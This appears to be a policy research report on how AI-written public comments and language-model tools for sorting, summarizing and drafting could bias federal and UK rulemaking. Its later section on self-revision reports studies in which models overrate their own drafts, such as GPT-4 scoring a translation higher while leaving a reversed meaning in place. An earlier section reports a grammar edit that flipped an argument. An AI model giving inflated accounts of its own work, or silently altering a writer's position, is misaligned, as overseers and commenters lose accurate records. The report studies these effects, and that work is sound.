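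These results apply to commenters who hand the whole job to a model. Someone who supplies a position and the facts behind it should get a letter closer to their own view. The comparison may also understate the differences, because the real comments run to 2026 and some people presumably wrote theirs with AI.

### Who gains from AI help

Arsenault and Kreps tested who benefits by having participants draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education, and raters consistently rated the AI-assisted comments higher in quality. But participants did not understand the policy any better, and education remained the best predictor of how well they understood it.

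AI help could therefore keep a reader from dismissing a less-educated commenter's valid point because of poor writing. It could also win consideration for a point based on a misreading of the proposal. Staff can rely less than before on a well-organized letter as a sign that its writer understood the rule.

Better writing may not bring better results. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) studied an AI writing tool that the petition site Change.org introduced in 2023. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers compared how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same period, which removes any trend common to all four. They measured access to the tool, partly because they did not trust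 detectors to identify petitions written with AI.

Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer and raised its reading level by about a grade and a half. Independent raters found petitions by people with access better written and more persuasive. But access did not raise the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days (estimated change −2.5 percentage points, uncertainty range −6.4 to +1.3) or the share that reached ten signatures.

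Before the tool arrived, longer petitions with more varied vocabulary tended to do better. Corpus and colleagues found that the tool gave many more petitions these features, but without the success that used to accompany them. The features may have reflected the writer's effort or commitment, which the tool couldn't supply. An agency's comment tool could similarly misjudge comments if it treated length and varied vocabulary as signs of seriousness. Agency staff differ from petition signers, though, because they have to answer a good argument even if it doesn't interest them.

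The petitions also became more alike. Their average similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.24 to about 0.30. This is consistent with the IRS officials' statement that AI words each comment differently, because AI-written texts can resemble one another more than independent human texts do and still be much less alike than copies of a form letter. The new average is far below the 95% threshold that Kim and colleagues used to remove near-duplicates. Software that filters near-duplicates this way could miss an AI-written campaign and leave staff to read the same argument in thousands of wordings.

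### When editing changes the position

Many commenters write a draft and ask a model to improve it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to a model. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among the 27 who used it heavily. Those participants also complained more often that the essay was not in their own voice.

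The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it. People with weaker opinions may have been more willing to let it write, so the model may not be the only reason the heavy users were neutral.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision, and asked three models to revise the same drafts. The models moved the essays further from the originals than the students did, and mostly in the same direction. This happened even when the models were told to correct only grammar. The distance measure responds to wording as well as meaning, so it can't show by itself that an argument changed.

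One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to fix the grammar, a Claude Haiku model reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the statement that America was not ready but added that this would last only until the cars could be introduced efficiently.

The same thing could happen to a comment. The owner of a small firm might write, "We can't meet this limit and you should drop it," and a model might turn that into a request for "a phased compliance schedule". A tool that sorts comments by stance could then correctly label the letter as conditional support, and the agency would have a false record of the owner's position. Nobody reading the docket could detect the error, because only the owner knows what the first draft said.

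### Unequal treatment without bias

Because AI-written comments differ in what they argue, an agency can't diagnose bias by comparing how its tool treats the two groups. Suppose a tool marks 66% of the AI-written comments in a docket as substantive and 34% of the human ones. Suppose also that 70% of the AI-written comments discuss a specific provision, compared with 30% of the human ones, and that the tool marks 90% of comments that discuss a provision and 10% of those that don't, whoever wrote them. The expected rates are then:

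- AI-written comments: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66
- Human comments: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34

The tool treated similar comments alike, and the whole 32-point gap comes from differences in the comments' content. The preference is warranted if discussing a provision is a good reason to call a comment substantive.

Equal rates can also hide a bias. Suppose experts who don't know which comments are AI-written would mark 50% of the human comments as substantive and 30% of the AI-written ones, because more of the human comments report facts that the agency doesn't have. A tool that marks 40% of each group would undervalue the human comments and overvalue the AI-written ones.

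Spangher and colleagues found that letters written by models cover more provisions and that letters written by people contribute more experience. Either difference could justify a higher rate for that group's letters. The balance will differ between a technical docket on satellite licensing and one on conditions in nursing homes.

If the detector used to sort comments into two groups tends to flag formal human prose, it will put some lawyers' letters in the "AI-written" group, and the agency will partly be comparing lawyers with everyone else.

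## Sorting and summarizing comments with a language model

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives a comment-review model a human version and an AI version of the same comment. Any claim that agencies' tools favor machine-written comments is therefore an inference from other tasks. But researchers have tested how models sort and summarize real comments. The closest experiment kept each comment the same and changed the signer's name and job, and the job had a small but consistent effect on the summary. Other studies found that models mostly agree on whether a commenter supports a proposal but often disagree on the comment's theme. They also found that summaries of many opinions tend to underrepresent unusual ones.

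### One comment with different signatures

For their experiment on summaries, Kim and colleagues removed everything that identified the writers of their 182 comments, then created versions of each comment with different invented names and jobs. A typical version opened with "My name is Mary Miller, and I am a street vendor" and closed with the same name. The 16 names suggested different races and genders, and each appeared with two jobs, street vendor and financial analyst. Eight models produced more than 106,000 summaries.

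Only the commenter's job had a consistent effect. On average, summaries of the street vendor's comments matched the originals in meaning about 1% less closely than summaries of the analyst's. All eight models showed this gap, which was smallest for Google's models, at about 0.9%, and largest for Anthropic's, at about 1.3%. Summaries of the street vendor's comments also used language that was, on average, 0.7 school grades simpler and sounded slightly more positive, though the measure of tone was less reliable. Gender made no difference. Race seemed to matter in some tests, but the results changed greatly with the names used, so the models may have been reacting to the particular names rather than to race.

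An earlier abstract, *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, reported much stronger bias from initial tests, including phrases such as "She urges" that appeared only for women. Kim and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and reported their results in far more detail, so their finding on gender deserves more weight.

The average difference was only 1%, but some individual failures were serious. One model summarized an unsigned EPA comment in detail, but when the same text carried a street vendor's signature, it wrote only "No further substantive feedback was provided." An official who read only that summary would have no reason to open the comment.

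Part of the average difference may come from how Kim and colleagues measured it. Their readability formula counts syllables, and "financial analyst" has six while "street vendor" has three. If a 100-word summary mentioned the writer's job once, that alone would change its grade level by about 0.35, which is half the reported difference. The job title could also affect the similarity score if "street vendor" is further from the usual language of environmental rules. Neither effect would explain a summary that leaves out the whole argument.

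### What AI polishing might change

Kim and colleagues also found that summaries kept more of the original meaning when comments had better content, organization, language use and vocabulary. Spelling and punctuation mattered much less. To check this, the researchers added 2 to 2.5 errors per 100 words to the weaker comments, including misspellings and missing articles. The errors made almost no difference to the summaries.

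It seems to follow that a commenter who uses a model only to fix typos would gain little, while one who uses it to reorganize a rambling letter might get a more faithful summary. An experiment supports the claim about typos, but the claim about reorganizing relies on a correlation. A well-organized comment may be easier to summarize because its writer had a clearer argument to begin with.

The quality ratings may also be biased. Two language models supplied them, and people settled the larger disagreements. If those models favored machine-written prose, they would have rated any AI-written comments in the sample higher, and the link between quality and faithful summaries would partly reflect AI authorship. Both dockets date from 2025, so some commenters probably used AI, but the analysis didn't separate their comments from the rest.

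The gap between the two jobs also seemed wider for lower-quality comments, although Kim and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. If it holds, AI help could benefit a street vendor more than a financial analyst.

### Removing duplicates

Duplicate removal can favor AI-written comments even if the software has no preference for them. Kim and colleagues retrieved 9,438 comments and discarded 6,923 (73%) as near-copies. Spangher and colleagues analyzed only one comment from each group of near-copies. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that more varied AI-written comments will strain tools that group near-copies.

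Suppose a docket has 10,000 comments. Of these, 6,000 are copies of one group's form letter, and 2,000 come from members of a rival group who each asked a chatbot to reword the same point. Individuals wrote the other 2,000 themselves. AI-written comments make up 20% of the docket. After the software removes the copies, one form letter remains, along with up to 2,000 chatbot versions and the 2,000 individual letters. AI-written comments could then make up about half of the comments passed to the next step.

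Counting themes or selecting comments from this reduced set in a later step could distort the results, because one campaign appears in it once and the other 2,000 times. An agency could limit the distortion by grouping comments by their claims instead of their wording, and by recording how many originals each remaining comment represents.

A language model could introduce bias if it chose the letter that represents each group. If asked for the clearest example, it might pick an AI-edited letter over a plainer one that contains an extra fact. Choosing at random would avoid this bias but could still omit the fact, so the software should also extract any sentence that appears in only one letter in the group.

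Some comments may never reach the model. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) examined 786,197 comments sent to EPA between 2010 and 2022 and found that 56.8% had their text only in an attachment. Many organizations comment this way. A tool that read only the comment box would miss the text of most of these comments, and testing the model for a preference among writing styles would not reveal the problem.

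### Deciding which comments are substantive

A model's preference for AI-written text has more opportunity to affect which comments it labels "substantive" than which it removes as duplicates, because the label requires it to judge what a comment contributes. No published study measures whether models apply the label more often to AI-written versions of the same points. Confident wording is one way this could happen, and there is some evidence for it.

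*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared AI-assisted and unassisted paragraphs by the same 1,501 people. About 10,000 readers rated the writers, and AI assistance made the writers seem more confident. It also made them seem more alike, partly because it changed readers' impressions most when the unassisted writing was weak. The typical spread of the confidence ratings fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested six model reviewers on research papers, and all six gave higher scores when the wording was confident. Together, these results suggest that AI help could lead a model to classify a hesitant comment as "substantive" without adding anything to its argument.

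The readers in the first experiment were people, so having staff check the tool's labels may not remove the effect. An advantage for AI-assisted comments wouldn't always be a mistake, since clearer writing can make a real point easier to see. But whether an agency has to respond to a comment doesn't depend on how well it is written.

The instructions can also change which comments a model accepts. Chicago Booth's *Banking on Climate* describes an experiment in which Tomy and Skobelev gave models different roles and asked them to accept or reject each of 581 comments on climate guidance for large banks. In the role of a Republican, or of someone protecting the wealthiest 1% of Americans, the models disfavored comments that called for climate action. In the role of a Democrat, or of someone concerned with worldwide welfare, they favored those comments. An agency is unlikely to use such blunt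 instructions, but a prompt that told the model to help defend the proposal might have a milder version of the same effect, which could easily outweigh a preference about prose.

A narrower task would leave less room for the model's preferences. Staff could ask the model to quote any passage that gives a fact, an alternative or an objection, and to name the part of the proposal it concerns, instead of asking whether the comment is substantive. Comments with no such passage would go in a separate pile, and staff would read a sample of them. Hesitant wording should then count less against a comment. This wouldn't guarantee neutrality, because some model judges in other experiments kept favoring their own answers even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

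### Grouping comments by theme

Models are good at telling whether a commenter supports a proposal. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on an Agriculture Department rule about which foods stores must stock if they accept federal food benefits. On the 150 comments that the researchers had labeled themselves, the models correctly identified support or opposition 93% to 96% of the time, averaged over five versions of the prompt. Accuracy was similar with the version that told the model to act as a senior federal policy analyst, so giving a model a neutral role may do little harm.

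The models agreed far less on the comments' themes. When they could name the main argument in their own words, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more than 230 different themes on average, and Mistral Medium produced 137. Najera and colleagues then gave all four models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up for the same docket.

| How the four models' labels compared | Free choice of theme | Experts' list |
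|---|---|---|
| All four gave the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| The models split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| The models gave three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| The models disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The first column probably overstates the disagreement. For a letter from a convenience store worker, one model's theme was "small store burden" and another's was "small business impact", which an official would treat as the same point. Najera and colleagues used software to merge labels with similar meanings, but they had no firm rule for how similar two labels had to be to be merged. The second column is stronger evidence of disagreement because the models chose from a fixed list. They still agreed on fewer than a third of the comments.

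Accuracy on one task did not reliably predict accuracy on the other. Mistral Medium was the best at identifying support or opposition with the open prompt, but with the list it matched the researchers' theme only 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Gemini. An agency that tested models only on support and opposition could easily choose the one that is worst at sorting comments by theme.

Neither result concerns who or what wrote the comments. A preference for machine-written comments could enter when the software builds the list of themes. AI-written texts tend to resemble one another, so they may form large, distinct groups that become themes, while an unusual point from one letter ends up in a residual category or is left out. Grouping software may also respond to how a comment is written. When Abdulhai and colleagues plotted student essays by their embeddings (the lists of numbers that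 such software compares), AI editing moved the essays into an area of the plot where no human-written essay had been. If AI editing shifted comments in the same way, the software might separate an AI-edited letter from an unedited one that made the same objection.

### The UK government's Consult tool

The largest published tests of a tool for sorting and summarizing comments come from Britain, where the government's Incubator for AI built Consult to analyze public consultations. Consult first proposes a list of themes based on all the responses. Policy staff edit the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

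*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live use of Consult, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The F1 score was 0.76, where 1 means that Consult found every theme the reviewers wanted and added no others. After the reviewers' corrections, most themes kept roughly the same rank by number of responses.

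Consult did much worse at identifying points that its list of themes didn't cover. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Some of the 793 labels were mistakes, and the reviewers later decided that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult generated and then condensed. The result still matters for a US docket because a comment that fits no existing theme may raise a new issue.

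A second evaluation, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), looks more impressive. It covers a consultation on disability benefits in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and the F1 score was 0.816. Two reviewers who worked on the same responses agreed completely only 65% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.710. The evaluation concludes that agreement was higher between Consult and reviewers than among the reviewers themselves.

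That comparison favors Consult because each reviewer saw Consult's answer before correcting it. A reviewer's final answers differ from Consult's only where that reviewer made a correction, but two reviewers' answers can differ wherever either of them made one. If two reviewers each changed 27% of the answers independently, they would both keep Consult's answer only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73) and would usually disagree on the rest. Staff had also revised the themes between the two phases of the evaluation. A fair test would have people assign themes before seeing Consult's answer.

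Seeing a model's answer seems to influence people. In a small part of their study, Najera and colleagues had one person label 40 comments and then look at the four models' labels. The person changed 21 of the labels, and 12 of the new labels matched a theme that a model had given. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but they weren't independent of the models. Consult's reviewers also worked fast, spending a median of 19 seconds on each response.

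Incubator for AI checked whether Consult worked equally well for people with and without a disability, and the F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.819 and 0.815. It didn't run the same check on AI-written and human-written responses. The closest comparison was a separate analysis of responses from a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult's F1 scores against two sets of human labels were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the two sets agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.48. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86. The evaluation includes no explanation for the jump, which is too large to be chance and probably reflects a change in the themes or the reviewing. Until someone explains it, relying on the higher figure for campaign letters would be unwise.

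The British government has already moved toward less checking. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. A UK government press release announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reading every response, though they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. Such a review could catch a misleading theme but would be less likely to catch one unusual comment in the wrong theme.

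### Ranking comments for close reading

When a docket is too large for a language model to read at once, software called a retriever first finds the comments that seem relevant to a question. It usually turns the question and every comment into embeddings, then ranks the comments by how closely their embeddings match the question's. Some retrievers rank machine-written text higher than human-written text, so bias can enter before a language model judges any of the comments.

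Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. They measured each kind of passage's share of the top five results, giving more weight to higher ranks. The five retrievers trained on examples that people had marked as relevant or not gave the machine-written versions a larger share on every collection, though some of the differences could be due to chance. On questions about finance, machine-written passages made up 58% to 61% of the weighted total.

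Training on relevance labels seems to cause much of this. Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had been trained without such labels and trained them further with labels. All three shifted toward machine text. For one of them, human passages' share of the top places on the finance questions fell from 60.5% to 40.6%. This is probably because the passages people had marked as relevant were, on average, more predictable to a language model than the others, and machine-written passages are also more predictable. A retriever can therefore learn to treat a style of writing as a sign of relevance. Predictability alone correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores, so other features of style must contribute.

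Of the five general-purpose embedding models, a type of software an agency might well use, one strongly favored human-written passages on most collections, and another mostly favored machine-written ones. An agency therefore can't predict which kind of text a product will favor from the type of software alone, and would need to check the specific product.

The wording of a request affects how much a retriever's preference can change which comments staff see. If staff ask for every comment that mentions tank seals, a comment ranked slightly lower still appears. If they ask for the ten best comments on tank seals, a slight preference can push a comment from tenth to eleventh and off the list. Staff can also run a keyword search alongside the retriever and review the comments that only the keyword search found.

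### Summarizing many comments together

Summaries of many opinions tend to lose the unusual ones. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives. They also asked each person whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Eighteen models then summarized the opinions, and the researchers scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person.

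People who placed themselves in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. These opinions scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. When the researchers picked groups at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps don't simply reflect the size of the groups. The scores came from a small model trained on human ratings, which agreed moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48).

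Some loss of this kind is reasonable when the goal is a general picture of public opinion, since a short summary can't include every detail. In rulemaking, though, an agency may have to answer a point that only one commenter raises. The loss could also favor AI-written comments even if the summarizing model has no preference for their prose, though no study has tested this on a docket. Models given a proposal tend to make broad, similar points and leave out personal experience, so their points are more likely to be the common ones that a summary keeps.

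A comment's place in the file may also matter. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models on summarizing debates in the European Parliament. The summaries tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and they represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. Speaking order had less effect when each speech was summarized separately, under fixed headings such as position, argument and proposal, and the results were combined afterward. The differences between languages and between political parties remained.

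The same method should work for comments. An analyst who pastes forty letters into a chatbot and asks for the main themes is using the approach that worked worst in the debates. If the tool first summarized each letter under fixed headings, staff could trace every statement in the final summary back to a letter, and could ask for a separate list of points that only one or two people made. Asking a second model whether the summary is fair would be a weaker safeguard, because general-purpose models' ratings of summaries in the deliberation study never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings.

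### How repeated selection adds up

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, 2,000 of them AI-written. A tool selects 500 for close reading, choosing AI-written comments at 1.5 times the rate of human-written ones. Staff then use the tool to pick 100 of the 500 for a briefing to senior officials, and it shows the same preference. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption. It falls within the 23% to 60% advantage Xu and colleagues found in simulated hiring, but nobody has measured the figure for comments.

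The tool chooses a share h of the human-written comments and a share 1.5h of the AI-written ones. For the first selection, 8,000h + 2,000 × 1.5h = 500, so h is about 4.5%, and the rate for AI-written comments is about 6.8%. The same calculation gives the second selection.

| Stage | All comments | Human-written | AI-written | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docket | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
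| Close reading | 500 | 364 | 136 | 27% |
| Briefing | 100 | 64 | 36 | 36% |

Each selection multiplies the ratio of AI-written to human-written comments by 1.5, from 0.25 to 0.375 and then to about 0.56. A human-written comment has a 0.8% chance of reaching the briefing, compared with 1.8% for an AI-written one. Of the 100 comments in the briefing, 64 are human-written, compared with 80 if the model had no preference.

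The preference behind these figures could be hard to notice. If the tool's scores followed a bell curve and AI-written comments scored only a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average, the tool would pick them at 1.5 times the rate of human-written comments in the first selection. Most human-written comments would still outscore many AI-written ones, and a reviewer looking at a few dozen scores would probably see nothing wrong.

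The result also depends on how the second selection works. The 36% figure assumes that the tool judges the 500 comments afresh and shows the same preference again. If it took the top 100 from its original ranking instead, the AI share would be about 30% under the same bell curve. If staff chose the 100 without the tool and had no preference, the share would stay at about 27%, but the comments left out of the first selection would still be missing. Staff could find some of them by also reading a random sample of the whole docket.

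The harm depends on what the missing comments said. If the 16 human-written comments displaced from the briefing repeated points from other comments, officials would have lost little. If one was the only letter about replacing sealed tanks, officials might never learn of the problem. Some AI-written comments may also have deserved their place, in which case part of the 1.5 would be warranted.

Even a comment that reaches officials may not change the rule. Fan and Yao traced 12,243 proposed requirements through 29 EPA rulemakings. EPA revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. But when they compared requirements within the same rulemaking, the link between comments and revisions was weaker and could have been due to chance (odds ratio 1.54, 95% interval 0.83 to 2.87). Most revisions were to requirements that no commenter had addressed.

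## Using a language model to review AI-drafted provisions

A comment can change a rule only if someone revises the draft in response, and at some agencies a language model may both read the comments and write the draft. There appears to be no published experiment in which a model chose between an AI-drafted provision and a human-written one, so the evidence again comes from other tasks. It suggests that lenient review may help an AI draft more than a model's preference for its own text does. The draft may also have an advantage because everyone else has to argue against it.

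### The Transportation Department's plan

The Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini is the most ambitious such plan to become public. ProPublica reported it in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed keywords from it into Gemini and got a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

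Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues in January that getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. Zerzan wanted rules to go from idea to White House review in 30 days and said they only needed to be "good enough". According to one staff member, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that the department wants models to make policy decisions rather than support the people who make them. The demonstration partly supports this claim, because a user who supplies only keywords leaves the substance to the model. The presenter responded to worries about errors by saying that staff would check the drafts. But the department has lost a net total of more than 100 attorneys since January 2025,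 so fewer people are available to check them.

It's unclear how far the plan has gone. Two federal technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called the claim marketing. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) covers a July panel whose speakers treated comment analysis as the established use of AI and warned that AI could take over more steps. The department doesn't appear to have published a rule that it acknowledges drafting with Gemini. Lee reported in August that it uses AI to categorize comments, so it could soon use models on both the draft and the objections to it.

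### SweetREX and the default of deletion

Public Citizen says SweetREX, the tool that recommends which rules to keep or delete, could choose rules to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyze the comments and draft the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion. SweetREX runs mainly on Gemini, according to *FAR from the APA*, a June 2026 Notice & Comment post by Goodwin and Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform.

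Accounts differ on how much agencies have used SweetREX. Goodwin and Salem write that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used it to review more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations, and that the tool reportedly wrote every deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. FedScoop found no entry for the tool in the housing department's AI inventory, and a person familiar with the internal documents couldn't tell whether any housing rule had changed because of it. Both accounts may be right, since a tool can review rules without anyone acting on the results.

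DOGE's instructions to housing staff made deletion the default. Staff had to record their reasons in a spreadsheet only if they disagreed with a proposed deletion. This requirement would favor the tool's recommendations even if the model had no bias. It could also matter more than any preference the model has about prose, because busy staff may accept a doubtful deletion rather than defend the existing rule in writing.

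DOGE also pitched SweetREX as a way to review more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, and estimated that people took about 36 hours, or about 1.3 seconds per comment. Even if 95% of the comments were copies that people could skip, reading the other 5,000 would take more than 400 hours at Raab's estimate of five minutes each. DOGE therefore greatly understated the human attention that the tool would replace.

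### Traces of AI in government documents

One way to look for undisclosed AI drafting is to run a detector on what governments publish. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran the detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese sources. They calculated the share of each document's text that Pangram flagged as AI-generated, then averaged those shares for each source. Every source scored near zero in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

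The detector found no sign of AI writing in Federal Register documents selected for AI-related keywords, or in news from the White House science office. But in 2026 it flagged an average of 10% of the text in *Military Review*, an Army journal, and 8% in news from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, though only 13 DARPA documents from that year were available.

The Federal Register result provides little evidence about the Transportation Department's plan. The sample included only 86 documents from 2026, all from before late April and all chosen for their connection to AI. If one in a hundred such documents were AI-drafted, a random sample of 86 would contain none about 42% of the time. Lawyers' edits might also remove the patterns used to detect AI text.

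Outside the United States, the highest scores came from China's internet regulator, at 13%, and its science ministry, at 11%. The regulator writes many of the country's rules on generative AI. But the ministry's documents were work briefings rather than legal texts, and Pangram's accuracy in Chinese has had little independent testing. The scores suggest that officials close to policymaking write with AI, but they don't establish that a model drafted any Chinese regulation. (Pangram helped fund the study.)

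### Where the draft could gain an advantage

Suppose Model A drafts the solvent rule and gives every plant 12 months to comply. The owner of a small plant writes that replacing its sealed tanks will take two years. A trade association submits replacement text, written by its lawyer, that gives small plants 24 months. Model A then summarizes the comments, compares the association's text with the draft and writes the final provision.

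The draft has an advantage before any comment arrives. Agencies mostly settle a rule before they take comments, and then use the final rule to answer them, according to another post on Notice & Comment. This also happens when people write the draft. But staff who spend months writing a provision usually have to consider several possible deadlines. If they instead receive a finished draft in 20 minutes, they may never discuss any deadline except the one the model chose.

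The summary can weaken an objection. "The tanks cannot be replaced in 12 months" is a factual claim that the agency may have to check. If Model A summarizes it as "some commenters asked for more time", the agency can answer that it considered the request. Most models agree more with government commenters than with other groups, which might make this softening more likely, though nobody has tested that on summaries.

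The preferences measured in other settings apply most directly when the model compares the two versions. AI-to-AI bias would favor the draft over the lawyer's text, but if the association had used a rival company's model, only an own-model premium or a family preference would favor the draft. The wording of the question also matters. Asking "Should the agency change this provision?" makes the draft the default unless the model finds a reason to reject it. The agency can start the two versions on equal terms by asking "Which of these provisions better meets the statute's purpose?" and presenting them in both orders.

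Even if Model A treats the objection as valid, it may not adopt the proposed remedy. It could write that plants "may request an extension for good cause", which sounds responsive but doesn't guarantee the owner a second year. Agencies sometimes adopt a commenter's wording directly, and a model that rephrases every suggestion might make that less common. If the agency then uses Model A to check whether the revised provision addresses the comment, the model will be judging its own interpretation of what the owner wanted.

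### What happens when models revise their own text

Researchers have tested the revision step more than the others, though not on rules. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models write a text, criticize it and revise it for up to ten rounds. A model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher than the old one. The researchers measured self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gave its own text and the true score, which came from a person, an automatic measure or a correct answer.

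The gap grew over the rounds of revision. A graduate student marked 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models before revision and another 50 after ten rounds. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points before revision and 14.6 afterward. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student's marks showed no measurable improvement in the translations.

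One of GPT-4's translations shows how this happened. The original sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 reversed the meaning, writing that rats without diabetes had developed it. In two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated" but did not fix the error. GPT-4 deducted 11 points from its first version and none from its last, while the human rater deducted 11 from both. A model revising the solvent rule could likewise improve the sentences but leave an impossible deadline in place.

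The growth in self-bias is weaker evidence of self-preference than it appears, because a model kept only revisions that it scored higher, so its recorded score could only rise. Suppose the quality never changes and the judge makes random errors that follow a bell curve. After ten revisions, the highest of the 11 scores will be about 1.6 standard deviations too high on average, even if the judge has no preference for its own text. Xu, Zhu and colleagues didn't have the models score other models' texts in the same way, so the experiment can't separate self-preference from this effect or from general leniency. Whatever the cause, an agency's drafting tool that keeps only the revisions it scores higher will show rising scores whether or not the provision improves.

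A more recent experiment includes the missing comparison. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, gave models writing tasks with instructions that a program could check, such as including a certain word or using only capital letters. When a draft broke an instruction, they found a small edit that the program confirmed would fix the problem without breaking any other instruction. They then asked two models whether to accept the edit. One had written the draft and was still in the same conversation, while the other came from a different family and saw the draft with no history. They told neither model that the program had approved the edit.

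| Model that wrote the draft | Drafts | Writer rejected the good edit | Other model rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% |

Overall, models rejected slightly fewer good edits to their own drafts than other models did, whereas defending their drafts would have led them to reject more. The difference was 5.1 percentage points and could be due to chance (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). Models rejected good edits to their own drafts at nearly the same rate in all four families. The gaps for Claude and Llama were large because some of the other models were much stricter than others.

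That uneven strictness makes the result less certain. The interval seems to rule out a self-preference above about 3 points, but strict comparison models could have hidden a larger one. Guey and Bougault caution that the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about 13 points. They used older, mid-tier models because stronger ones make too few mistakes on these tasks.

Writers that rejected a good edit cited a flaw in it, such as a broken rhyme scheme, in 38 of 39 cases. In the other case, the model simply preferred the original. Stated reasons may not be the real cause of a model's choice, but some of these objections were sound, because an edit can satisfy the program and still spoil the limerick.

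The two experiments are compatible, because a model can greatly overrate its own draft, as in the translations, and still be no less likely than another model to accept a specific correction. This suggests an agency would do better to give a drafting model a precise edit from a commenter than to ask it whether its draft needs work. However, the edits tested had an objectively correct answer, which most disputes over a rule lack.

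### Why legal drafting has few checkers

Software can check some features of a provision, such as whether every cross-reference leads somewhere, whether the text uses a defined term consistently and whether the deadline in the preamble matches the one in the rule. It could also have caught the missing regulatory text in the Transportation Department's demonstration. Language models do well on similar tasks. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested models on formal details of 101 Polish procurement appeals, such as whether a party had paid the fee. GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time.

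No program can check whether 12 months is a reasonable time to replace sealed tanks, because the answer depends on suppliers, costs, the harm from the solvent and how much weight the statute gives to each. Competent lawyers may also disagree about whether the statute allows a separate deadline for small plants. SweetREX's documents list *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about who interprets unclear statutes, among the criteria for judging whether a rule complies with the law. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the decision describes the relevant categories only vaguely. A model can give a confident verdict based on such a criterion, but nobody can check that verdict the way a program checks capital letters.

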